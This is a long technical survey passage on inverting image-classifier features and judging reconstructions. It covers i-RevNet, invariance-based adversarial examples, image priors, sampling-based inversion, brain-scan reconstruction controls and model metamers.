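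Later experiments didn't settle the dispute. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) repeats a count from a review by Geiger, in which six studies observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results. *Learning in PINNs* (2024) found that the results still depend on the choice of bins. When the bins were scaled to each layer's range, every layer held most of the information about the input from early in training, with some loss later, while fixed bins gave mixed results.

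The binned estimates measure whether the features of different images are moving closer together relative to the bins. Such clustering may well help classification. But two images with very similar features are still distinguishable in principle, so compression in this sense doesn't show that a network has discarded the difference between them.

### A classifier with an exact inverse

Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders had shown that AlexNet's layers could store much more detail if they were trained to reconstruct images. To test the claim that discarding detail is necessary, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, a network that can't discard anything before its final step, and trained it to classify images.

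Each block in i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = v and v′ = u + F(v),

where F consists of three convolutions with ReLUs and rescaling. The inverse is

v = u′ and u = v′ − F(u′).

For example, let F(v) = max(0, v − 2), and start from u = 5 and v = 3. Since F(3) = 1, the block outputs u′ = v = 3 and v′ = u + F(v) = 6. To go back, we read v = 3 from u′, compute F(3) = 1 again and subtract it from 6 to recover u = 5. F has no inverse, since it maps 0, 1 and 2 all to 0, but the block can still be inverted because v passes through unchanged, which lets us compute F(v) again.

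Ordinary networks also shrink their feature maps by pooling or by skipping positions. i-RevNet instead takes each 2 × 2 patch of a map and places its four values in four separate channels. The map becomes half as wide and half as high, but the number of values stays the same. The network loses information only after the last block, when it averages each channel over all positions, applies ReLU and computes the 1,000 class scores.

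Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. One is bijective, with 150,528 numbers in every layer, as many as in the image. The other is wider because it pads the image with zeros to make room for more channels. RevNet, in the table, is an earlier network with similar blocks that still uses pooling.

| Network | Wrong first guesses | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
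| RevNet, 56 layers | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider version matches ResNet's accuracy but has seven times as many weights. The bijective version has about as many weights as ResNet, but its error rate is two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this gap to its narrower early layers and think more tuning would reduce the gap. Invertibility may therefore reduce accuracy, but even the bijective version recognises objects about as well as ordinary networks of its time, so good recognition on ImageNet doesn't require discarding detail in the convolutional layers. Compression in the strict sense also can't explain why i-RevNet generalises, since all its blocks preserve the mutual information with the input.

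They proposed that successive layers instead rearrange the information, drawing images of the same class together and separating the classes. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the position-averaged features from each depth, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose with depth similarly for i-RevNet and ResNet. At the end of i-RevNet, classifiers using only the 200 or so directions in which the features varied most were nearly as accurate as those using all directions.

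The computed inverse recovered ImageNet photographs from their features with an error of about three parts in a million, and it could even recover random noise. It needed no image prior, but it did need the exact features. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the features respond to small changes in different directions, each a particular pattern of change across the pixels. Of the 150,528 directions, the strongest 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared response and the strongest 10,000 for 97%. On average, then, a change along one of the remaining 140,000 directions affects the features only about a sixtieth as much as an equal change along one of the top 1,000. A gradient search can easily miss details that affect the features so weakly, and it may have missed colour in AlexNet's logits for this reason.

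i-RevNet is a special design, so its success doesn't show how much detail ordinary networks keep. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* provides a small recent measurement for ResNet-50, using two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. A chestnut patch on the wing helps to tell them apart, and it fades in pictures decoded from the later blocks. At block 16, the last one, classifiers trained on the features identified the species correctly in 93.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for classifiers trained on the decoded pictures. The test used only 60 photographs, so the gap is six or seven birds. If it holds up, an ordinary network also keeps some detail that seems to have gone from its reconstructions.

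### One image's logits with another image's content

A network can preserve a detail in its layers without using it to classify. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) modified i-RevNet to find out what the logits ignore. They removed the final averaging and projection and used 1,000 of the numbers in the last layer directly as the logits. The classifier ignores the other numbers, but inverting the network requires them. This network had an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, between those of a 19-layer VGG network (28.7%) and an 18-layer ResNet (30.4%).

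The method changes an image's content without changing its logits by combining the logits from image A with the remaining numbers from image B and running the network backwards. Suppose a tiny network turns the pair (a, b) into a logit a + b and a leftover number b. Image A is (4, 1), with a logit of 5, and image B is (2, 7), with a leftover of 7. Combining the 5 with the 7 gives the image (−2, 7), whose logit is also 5. The method needs no search, so the result can't be attributed to remaining error in feature space.

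On ImageNet, the new images looked like B but had the logits of A. Any object could apparently be given any set of logits, and so any set of probabilities for the 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in a 152-layer ResNet, where they used gradient descent to match the logits approximately. They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a tiny change alters the network's answer while a person still sees the same object. Here a person sees a different object and the network's answer stays the same. (Later researchers tested people on related images, called model metamers.)

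Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder could still recover colours and rough positions from logits because it only had to deal with real photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that their combined images would follow the distribution of real data only if the logits were independent of the other numbers. In real photographs both depend on the object, so a photograph of B's object will rarely have A's logits.

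### Making the unused numbers uninformative

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards only a high probability for the correct label. Once one cue predicts the label reliably, this objective does little to make the network use others. The remaining evidence can stay among the numbers that the classifier doesn't use. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on those numbers was even more accurate than the logits.

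Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, includes this second classifier in the training. If p is the probability that the logits give to the correct label, and q is the probability that the second classifier gives to it, the loss for one image is

−log p + log q.

The second classifier learns to make q as large as possible, while the main network learns to make p large and q small. Because the main network is invertible, it can't destroy the evidence and has to move it into the logits. A further term in the loss encourages the logits and the ignored numbers to be statistically independent. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that training succeeds completely and that the ignored numbers don't become more informative about the label when the data change.

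Jacobsen and colleagues could turn a digit into almost any other without changing the logits of a network trained in the standard way. When the network was trained with the new loss, the same manipulation changed the style of the handwriting but not the digit.

They also tested whether the network would stop relying on a single cue. In one set of training images, the position of an extra pixel at the left edge revealed the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test images had randomly assigned textures.

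| Network and training | Errors without the extra pixel | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, standard | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks made almost no errors on the training images. The improvement of up to 38 percentage points that Jacobsen and colleagues highlight is relative to the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss reduced errors by 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. With the new loss, the network still misread more than a third of the digits once the pixel was gone, although the digits were intact and the network had kept all the information needed to read them.

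## How much of a reconstruction comes from the image prior, 2016–2026

The decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2016 drew sharp edges even where AlexNet's features left their position uncertain. Image priors have since become much stronger, so reconstructions look better, but it is even harder to tell by looking which details the features determined.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used that decoder as the prior for a related task, activation maximisation. Like Simonyan's class images, this starts without an original photograph and looks for an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Instead of adjusting pixels, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the decoder's input. If G is the decoder for FC6 and y is a list of 4,096 FC6 features, the search maximises

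Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where Φ_h is the activation of neuron h, and the second term is a small penalty on the size of y. The search can only reach images that the decoder is able to draw, which excludes most of the unnatural patterns that a search over pixels would find. Many of the resulting images, such as a table lamp and a small bird called a brambling, looked almost real.

The lamp's shape and colours might reflect what the neuron had learned or what the decoder produces by default. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with AlexNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the other half contained altered versions. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They then used the same decoder to visualise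 neurons from all three.

Neurons trained on ordinary photographs produced images of whole objects with natural colours and sharp edges, while those trained on altered photographs produced images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details. The decoder had learned from ordinary photographs, so these distortions must have come from the neurons.

A similar check explained why some images showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that few training photographs for these classes showed the object in a standard view, only 2% for school buses compared with 49% for bramblings. When they moved the standard views from five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network, the images produced for the new classes' neurons showed whole buses and standing terriers.

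The tests show that a neuron with a strong preference can override the prior, but they don't cover neurons with no preference. If a neuron responded equally to lamps of any colour, the decoder would still have to choose a colour, and the picture would look just as definite. Picture quality is also a poor guide to the network, since it dropped for networks whose design differed from AlexNet's, including the more accurate ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the decoder suits AlexNet best, or that deeper networks make the search harder.

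### An untrained network as the prior

A trained decoder is a strong prior, but it may reproduce content typical of its training photographs. Total variation avoids this because it contains no information about particular objects, but it is a weak prior. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) offers an option between the two. It generates the image with a convolutional network that has not been trained on any photographs, so the prior comes only from the network's structure.

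Let f be this network, θ its weights and z its input, a fixed block of random noise. The weights start at random values. To invert a layer, the search adjusts θ to minimise

‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖²,

where Φ₀ stands for the target features, as before. The reconstruction is f_θ(z). The search starts again with new random weights for every picture, which takes several minutes.

Searching over a network's weights instead of the pixels makes a difference, even though a network with two million adjustable weights can produce almost any image, including random noise. Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixels and the features only require the first to be 4. A search over the pixels that starts from (0, 0) ends at (4, 0), since nothing changes the second pixel. If the pixels are instead written as s + a and s + b, every pair of values is still possible, but gradient descent from zero raises s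 and a equally until both are 2, which gives (4, 2). The second pixel rises because it shares s with the first, even without a penalty for roughness.

A convolutional network shares its weights much more widely, since it applies the same kernels at every position. Ulyanov and colleagues connect this with self-similarity, the tendency of small patches in an image to resemble each other. They fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a copy with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two far more quickly than the others. But it eventually fits noise too, so the result depends on when the fitting stops. When they used the method to clean up a heavily compressed cartoon, the blocky artefacts were gone after 2,400 steps and had returned by 50,000.

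Enlarging small images gives a rough measure of how much a network's structure can achieve without training. The scores below are for images from two standard test sets, enlarged to four times their width. They are in decibels, and higher scores mean smaller pixel errors.

| Method | Set5 | Set14 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth interpolation (bicubic) | 28.43 | 26.05 |
| Untrained network | 29.90 | 27.00 |
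| Network trained on many images (SRResNet) | 32.10 | 28.53 |

Ulyanov and colleagues judged by eye that the untrained network closed most of the gap between interpolation and the trained networks. By these scores it closed about 40%, which is still a lot for a network that was not trained on any other images.

They then inverted AlexNet from CONV1 to the logits and compared the pictures with those from total variation and from Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 decoder. The untrained network gave much clearer pictures than total variation, especially at FC6 and FC7, where total variation left a lot of noise and the network's pictures were often still interpretable. They also considered the network's pictures more informative than the decoder's, which drift towards an average. They compared the pictures only by eye, without error scores.

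These pictures are useful because the prior has no knowledge of objects. If a recognisable beak appears in a reconstruction from FC6, the untrained network can't have learned it from other birds. However, the search also uses AlexNet's weights, which were trained on photographs, and Simonyan's class images show that gradients through a classifier can create parts of a typical goose without a source photograph. The beak could therefore be a typical one instead of the one in the photograph. The red funnel that appeared on the boat reconstructed by Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo may be an example. Many boats have funnels, and the researchers suggest that their network may give many related images very similar features.

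The untrained network isn't biased towards a particular set of training photographs, but its structure still favours some preimages over others. When Ulyanov and colleagues used it to fill holes in photographs, it extended textures from the surrounding area, and they didn't expect it to work for a missing part of a face. The results also changed with the number of layers and the connections between them.

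### Sampling the possible originals

Every method described so far returns one image at a time. Mahendran and Vedaldi could restart their search from different points to get others, but the variety of the results depended on those starting points, so it didn't show how common each kind of preimage is among real photographs. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained a model of the distribution of images that could have produced a given set of features, in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*. Sampling from the model gives any number of reconstructions.

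In the max-pooling example, seven whole-number pairs have a maximum of 3, such as (3, 1) and (0, 3). If all seven were equally likely to begin with, an ideal sampler would return each of them equally often, rather than returning their average, (2.14, 2.14). Every sample would contain a 3, because the feature fixes the maximum, but the position of the 3 and the other number would vary.

Their model, a version of PixelCNN++, draws an image one pixel at a time from left to right and top to bottom. It predicts a probability for each possible value of the next pixel, given the pixels already drawn and the features φ:

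p(x | φ) = p(x₁ | φ) × p(x₂ | x₁, φ) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, φ) × …

Training minimises −log p(x | φ) for real images. This solves a problem that Dosovitskiy and Brox had left open, where a decoder can ignore random noise and always return the same picture. A model that gave all its probability to (3, 1) would have an infinite loss whenever the original was (0, 3). Spreading the probability evenly over the seven pairs gives the lowest average loss, log 7, or 1.95 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

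Nash and colleagues tested small networks with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a layer of logits. They trained these on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). Samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Samples from the second kept positions, styles and colours but varied in fine detail. For CIFAR-10, samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, although colours and textures were still consistent. For handwritten digits, even samples from the ten logits kept the slant and style of the handwriting.

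Nash and colleagues trained three networks on affNIST, a public dataset of handwritten digits with random shifts, rotations and stretching. One of the networks used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map, wherever it occurs in the image. Squared-error reconstructions from this network's FC3 were a blur because they averaged over the possible images. The samples showed the digit in many different places but with the right style and rotation, so the network had lost the position and little else that was visible. Without global pooling, the samples also had the digit in the right place.

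The model's loss also gives a lower limit on the mutual information between images and features:

I(x; φ) ≥ H(x) − average of −log p(x | φ),

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the image before seeing the features. By this measure, global pooling removed about 4.5 nats, roughly the information needed to pick one of 86 equally likely positions. The network without any convolutions had the lowest limit of the three, although its samples did show where the digit was. A total number of nats doesn't reveal which details are missing.

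Changes in the limit also don't always match what people see. The limit fell by far the most between the two convolutional layers, where the samples looked little different, rather than at FC3, where they changed a lot. Nash and colleagues suggest that fine pixel detail, which people barely notice, accounts for more information than one would expect.

They also followed a digit classifier through training. The limit rose and then fell in every layer, which they took as support for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's compression phase in a network with ReLUs. But the limit depends on how well the inversion model can decode the features, so if they become harder to decode during training, the limit falls even when the true mutual information stays the same.

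### What stays the same and what varies

These methods treat whatever stays constant across samples as information that the features preserve, and whatever varies as information that the network has discarded. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) state this reasoning explicitly in *Making Sense of CNNs*.

Their own method begins with an autoencoder that compresses an image to a code c of 128 numbers and decodes it again. An invertible network t then separates the code into what the features φ determine and a remainder v. The calculation runs in both directions:

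v = t(c | φ) and c = t⁻¹(v | φ).

Training makes v behave like standard random noise, independent of φ. To create a new reconstruction, Rombach and colleagues draw a random v, combine it with the photograph's features to get a code, and decode that code into a picture.

For example, suppose one number in the code stands for the brightness of the background, and t⁻¹ computes it as m + s × v, where m and s are learned functions of the features. Let m be 60 and the random v be 1.5. If the features determine the brightness almost exactly, s might be 2, which gives a brightness of 63. If they barely constrain it, s might be 20, which gives 90. The spread of the samples therefore shows how tightly the features constrain each part of the code.

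Rombach and colleagues compared their AlexNet reconstructions of a set of animal photographs with those from a 2016-style decoder. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the overall statistics of a set of generated images differ from those of real images. A lower FID is better.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 (logits) | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
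| Sampling with an invertible network | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| Decoder | 25.2 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 36.1 | 352.6 |

The FID score for sampling hardly changes from CONV5 to the final output, although the features constrain the image less and less. FID measures whether images look real, and a strong prior can keep them looking real even when the features contain little information. Lost information probably doesn't explain the decoder's collapse in the last column. If the final output is the softmax probabilities, it determines the logits almost completely, but many of the probabilities are too small for a decoder to use easily.

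They then applied the method to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 reconstructions for each of 100 photographs at several depths. The variety of the reconstructions grew roughly exponentially with depth. Head pose varied more at deeper layers, as one would hope in a network that identifies people from any angle. Glasses, however, appeared consistently in samples from every layer, which suggests that FaceNet encoded them as part of a person's identity.

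Rombach and colleagues checked this without relying on the samples. They edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, beard, smile or glasses, and measured how much the FaceNet features changed. Editing the glasses or the apparent gender changed them most. This is the same kind of test as changing the hue of the apple, and it makes the conclusion about glasses much more secure.

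The extra check matters because a detail can be the same in every sample without coming from the features. If all plausible photographs with certain features have a blue sky, every sample will have a blue sky, just as the decoders for greyscale descriptors coloured skies blue. In the pooling example, if the larger number always came first in natural signals, every sample would start with 3, although the features still wouldn't record its position.

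Rombach and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave it pictures that contained only a patch of texture, such as an animal's fur. The images sampled from its features consistently showed complete animals of the matching kind. The patches had no heads or legs, so the features can't have preserved any. The features of the fur also fit the whole animal, and the prior, learned from photographs of animals, supplied the body. With another ResNet-50, trained on images with altered textures, the method could instead turn sketches into animals, which suggests that this network relied more on shape. The samples don't show what was in the input pictures, but they are good evidence of which images have similar features in each network.

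Variation between samples can also mislead, because a sampler may fail to use information that the features contain. Nash and colleagues tested for this by passing their samples back through the classifier and measuring how far the resulting features were from the original image's. These are the average distances for CIFAR-10.

| Image compared with the original | CONV1 | CONV2 | FC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
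| Nearest training photograph | 0.041 | 0.096 | 0.528 |
| One random sample | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.739 |
| Closest of ten samples | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.579 |

For the convolutional layers, the samples matched the features much better than any training photograph did. At FC3 the match was worse, even when Nash and colleagues kept the best of ten samples. An ideal sampler would produce only images with the right features, so some of the variety at FC3 must come from the model's errors rather than from invariance. Nash and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their model approximates the true range of images.

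Rombach's method is also limited by its autoencoder, which stores a picture in only 128 numbers. Any detail that doesn't fit can't appear correctly in a sample, even if AlexNet preserved it. The decoder has to fill in individual hairs and whiskers using what it learned in training. The method can therefore show whether features determine pose or colouring, but it provides little information about fine detail.

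Holding the prior's contribution fixed is one way to reduce its influence. Rombach and colleagues did this to study an adversarial attack, in which an almost invisible change made a network label a Siamese cat as a mountain lion. They calculated v from the original photograph, then combined the same v with the features of the altered one. Any difference between the two reconstructions must therefore come from the change in the features, not from a new random choice. The reconstructions looked increasingly like a mountain lion in deeper layers.

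### Feature maps and single embeddings

Current image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 provide both a feature map, with a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the image, and a single pooled embedding for the whole image. These are very different targets for inversion. The CLIP map mentioned earlier, with 768 numbers per patch, has as many numbers as the image it came from, while a pooled embedding of the same width has 768 in total.

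A trained decoder can invert feature maps from these encoders quite well. *VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as well known for features that carry a lot of visual information, and uses such inversions to compare two ways of compressing DINO maps. The paper compresses the maps because large ones made it difficult to train a model to predict how a video's features would change. Both methods keep the grid of patches but reduce the number of values in each patch.

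The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the features vary most. The alternative was a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress the features and restore them from a slightly noisy code. It minimises

½ ‖φ − φ̂‖² + β × D,

where φ̂ is the restored map and D measures how far the distribution of the codes is from standard random noise. The encoder that produces φ doesn't change. Boduljak and colleagues then decoded the restored features to images. After PCA the images were blurry, while the autoencoder preserved far more detail.

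This is a fair use of reconstructions even though the decoder has its own prior, because the comparison concerns what happened to the features before decoding. The blur after PCA also suggests that DINO encodes some visual detail in directions where its features vary little. This resembles the result for i-RevNet, whose features responded only weakly to most pixel changes. In both cases, a method that focuses on the strongest directions would make the features seem less informative than they are.

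The same work includes a case where the correct amount of variation is known. A single video frame shows where objects are but not how fast they are moving, so Boduljak and colleagues simulated 64 futures for each of 128 computer-generated scenes by changing the objects' initial speeds. A model trained on squared error predicts an average of the possible futures, just as a decoder trained that way averages the possible images, while their model samples individual futures. Its best sample beat the average of its samples by a much larger margin on these scenes than on real street videos, where only one future is available for comparison. Image inversion usually has the same limitation as the street videos, because each set of features comes with one known original and a plausible sample that differs from it counts as an error.

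With a single embedding, the prior is likely to matter much more. The version of CLIP used in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) reduces a 336 by 336 pixel image, or 338,688 numbers, to 768 numbers, one for every 441 in the image. An image can also match part of such an embedding for reasons that nobody would notice.

While studying why the CLIP embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings form separate groups, Asperti used gradient ascent to alter four AI-generated paintings so that their embeddings moved along the main direction of variation among the paintings. No pixel value could change by more than about 5% of its full range. The new images looked almost identical to the originals, but their embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two main directions. Along the main direction, the four paintings had started between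 −0.45 and 0.03, and one moved from 0.03 to 0.43.

These directions describe one collection of paintings, not CLIP embeddings in general. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a close match in CLIP space as proof of a good reconstruction. A search could improve the match by adding a faint pattern instead of correcting the visible content. A picture that looks right to a person could also have an embedding noticeably different from the original's.

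### Plausible pictures from brain activity

The same problem is more severe when researchers reconstruct images from brain scans. Many of them first use the scan to predict the features of a vision network, then turn those features into a picture with a pretrained generator. The predicted features are estimates from a noisy signal, and the generator will still produce a realistic picture when that signal contributes almost nothing.

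In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine. They report that Shirakawa and colleagues obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data, by generating many images and selecting good ones afterwards. The brain data couldn't have determined the content of these pictures, a failure the review calls spurious reconstruction.

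Part of the problem can arise before the generator draws anything. A common way to predict features from a scan is ridge regression, whose output is always a weighted sum of the features in its training set:

φ̂ = m₁φ₁ + m₂φ₂ + … + m_Nφ_N.

The scan determines the weights m. If the training pictures fall into a few groups, such as beaches, kitchens and trains, the predictions tend to stay near combinations of those groups. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They found that the CLIP text features of a widely used set of brain-scan images form roughly 40 clusters, with substantial overlap between training and test images. A decoder could score well on such a test by identifying the right cluster and using the generator to produce a typical example.

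Standard scores don't reliably reveal this. Many studies ask whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct picture than to another one, so guessing is right half the time. Suppose that the test pictures fall into k equally large categories and a decoder always identifies the category but nothing else. It is right whenever the other picture comes from a different category, and half the time when it comes from the same one. Its accuracy is

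(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1.

This gives 75% with 2 categories and 95% with 10. With 40 it would be nearly 99%, even with no correct details that distinguish one beach from another.

A better test is to have people choose between two reconstructions that the same method made from different brain patterns, as in the studies below. The generator makes both options equally realistic, so it can't by itself raise the score above chance. Zhang and colleagues collected the results for five methods from two reports. The table shows the percentages of correct choices for complex scenes that participants either saw or imagined while in the scanner.

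| Method | Seen scenes | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| MindEye1 | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| MIRAGE | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| iCNN | 73.2% | 70.0% |

MindEye2 had the best score for seen scenes and the worst for imagined ones. Participants imagined pictures they had memorised, and the brain signal is weaker when people imagine a picture than when they look at it. A high score on a strong signal evidently doesn't guarantee that a method can use a weak one. Zhang and colleagues treat the change in ranking as a warning sign, not as a controlled comparison, and the change doesn't show how much of the drop comes from MindEye2's prior.

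Measured accuracy also depends on how the reconstructions are judged. For iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures, people chose correctly about 66% of the time, but an automatic comparison based on CLIP was correct only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Another test uses pictures that the prior would not produce by default, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their altered photographs. In one brain study, participants saw or imagined simple artificial shapes, unlike the natural photographs used for training. People matched the reconstructions to the right shape 91% of the time for seen shapes and 83% for imagined ones. Matching by pixel comparison was correct 70.5% of the time for seen shapes and only 51.9% for imagined ones. People could therefore recognise something in the reconstructions of imagined shapes that hardly showed up in the pixel comparison.

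Zhang and colleagues combine existing controls into a measure they call neural dependence. It compares a method's normal score with its score when it receives the brain data from a different trial. The method, its generator and the random choices stay the same. The normalised version is

(score with the right data − score with the wrong data) / (score with the right data − chance).

The result depends on the choice of wrong data. Suppose a method scores 80% with the right scan, and chance is 50%. The measure is the drop in score with a wrong scan, divided by this 30-point margin over chance. With a scan from a trial that showed a different category, the score falls to 50%, so the measure is 30/30, or 1. With a scan from a trial that showed another picture in the same category, the score falls only to 75%, so the measure is 5/30, or about 0.17. Most of the success then comes from recognising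 the category, and little from details specific to the picture.

The same test would work for decoders of vision networks. A researcher could give the decoder the features of another photograph from the same class and check how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Researchers can also pass the reconstruction back through the network and compare its features with the target features, which is much harder to do with a brain.

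Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated their measure on independent data. They also note that a positive result within a category is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't confirm each visual detail. For example, a method might correctly recover a large dark object on the left side of a beach, but the generator might draw a rock when the participant saw a boat.

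## Images that match for the network but not for people, 2019–2026

A strong image prior can make a reconstruction recognisable when the features alone would not. Researchers who compare a network's invariances with those of human vision therefore leave the prior out and ask people what they recognise in the result. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test and called the images model metamers. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as one colour. A model metamer matches a photograph in a network's features at some layer but may look different to a person.

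If a layer ignores only the differences that people also ignore when they name an object, every image that matches a photograph of a dog at that layer should still look like a dog. If people can't recognise some of these images, the layer has invariances that human vision lacks.

### Generating and checking the images

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the test to a wider range of networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They searched from random noise much as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done, but added no penalties on the image. Each search ran for 24,000 steps.

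ReLU made some layers hard to match. Suppose a unit should have the value 3, but the starting noise gives it −2 before the ReLU. Its output is 0, and a slightly different image would leave it at 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient even though it needs to rise. Feather and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the matched layer had no ReLU, which let the search raise such units, but the features still passed through the ReLU.

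An image had to pass two checks before people saw it. On three measures, its features had to match the photograph's more closely than expected by chance, based on a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to assign the image and the photograph to the same one of 16 everyday categories.

People then sorted the images into the same 16 categories. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and clicked on an icon such as a bear, a bicycle or a clock. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each of the 400 photographs, so nobody could recognise a metamer from its original. On unaltered photographs, participants did about as well as an earlier laboratory group, who had named 89% correctly, or better.

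This test is more lenient than the classical one, in which people must be unable to tell two stimuli apart. People can tell images apart by details unrelated to the object, and Feather and colleagues didn't expect a network trained only to name objects to keep all of those details.

### Recognition from early to late layers

The 2023 experiments included ten networks trained to label photographs, five of them on larger training sets than usual. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the originals, and for most networks people recognised them fully. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers and were close to guessing at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Their mistakes followed no reliable pattern. But the networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. How closely a metamer matched the target features didn't predict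 whether people recognised it.

Feather and colleagues' 2019 study had found the same decline with three image networks and 16 participants. Both studies also found it in networks that recognise spoken words, where many of the late-layer metamers sounded like noise. One speech network in the 2019 study had random weights, and people could recognise its metamers from every convolutional layer. The trained networks' metamers became unrecognisable at earlier layers, so training must have added at least some of the invariances that people lack.

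Many of these invariances are particular to one network. In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from image networks, when people recognised few of a layer's metamers, other networks usually recognised few as well. If the networks had all learned the same inhuman invariances, they would have recognised each other's metamers even when people could not. In the 2019 study, late-layer metamers generally went unrecognised even by a network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Some invariances therefore depend on chance events in training and aren't needed for the task.

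### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples of the familiar kind, with tiny changes that alter the network's answer, as training material. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the correct label in spite of it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y) for images x with labels y. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

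max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change allowed.

Suppose a network could distinguish cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, or by a faint pixel pattern that differs between the two sets of photographs. Redrawing the ears moves an image by a distance of 30, while reversing the faint pattern moves it by 1. If ε is 3, the algorithm can reverse the pattern in any training image, so the pattern no longer helps and the network has to rely on the ears. A later search for an image with a dog's features must then produce something like a dog's ears, because adding the faint pattern to noise is no longer enough.

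Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training. They started from one photograph and changed it until its features in the layer before the logits matched those of a second photograph, the target, with no penalty on the image. With the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its features were close to the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, whichever photograph they started from.

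They then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. In the ordinary network, the search could come close to the target features without moving far. In the adversarially trained network, it couldn't match them closely until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. We would expect this from the example with the ears, since adversarial training keeps small changes to the photograph from producing a match.

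The method also worked for structured random patterns and for photographs of classes that the adversarially trained network had never learned, so the features describe more than the training categories. Engstrom and colleagues interpret adversarial training as a prior on the features a network can learn. In their experiments, the assumption about images enters during training rather than during the search. The recognisable pictures are evidence about adversarially trained networks, not about what an ordinary ResNet-50 has kept or lost.

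### Which changes helped people recognise the images

Engstrom and colleagues judged most of their pictures by eye. Feather and colleagues later ran controlled trials with people to test adversarially trained networks and networks modified in several other ways.

| Change to the network | People's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Sometimes better in middle layers, near guessing in the last |
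| Training on restyled photographs, to reduce reliance on texture | No detectable difference |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better in late layers, but still well below photographs |
| Training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones | No comparable benefit |
| Less aliasing | Much better in middle layers, little change in the last |

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the test to networks that process graphs, also describes adversarial training as the most effective change in the 2023 study. The forced choice between 16 categories probably inflates the results, because people can sometimes guess the right category from a badly distorted image.

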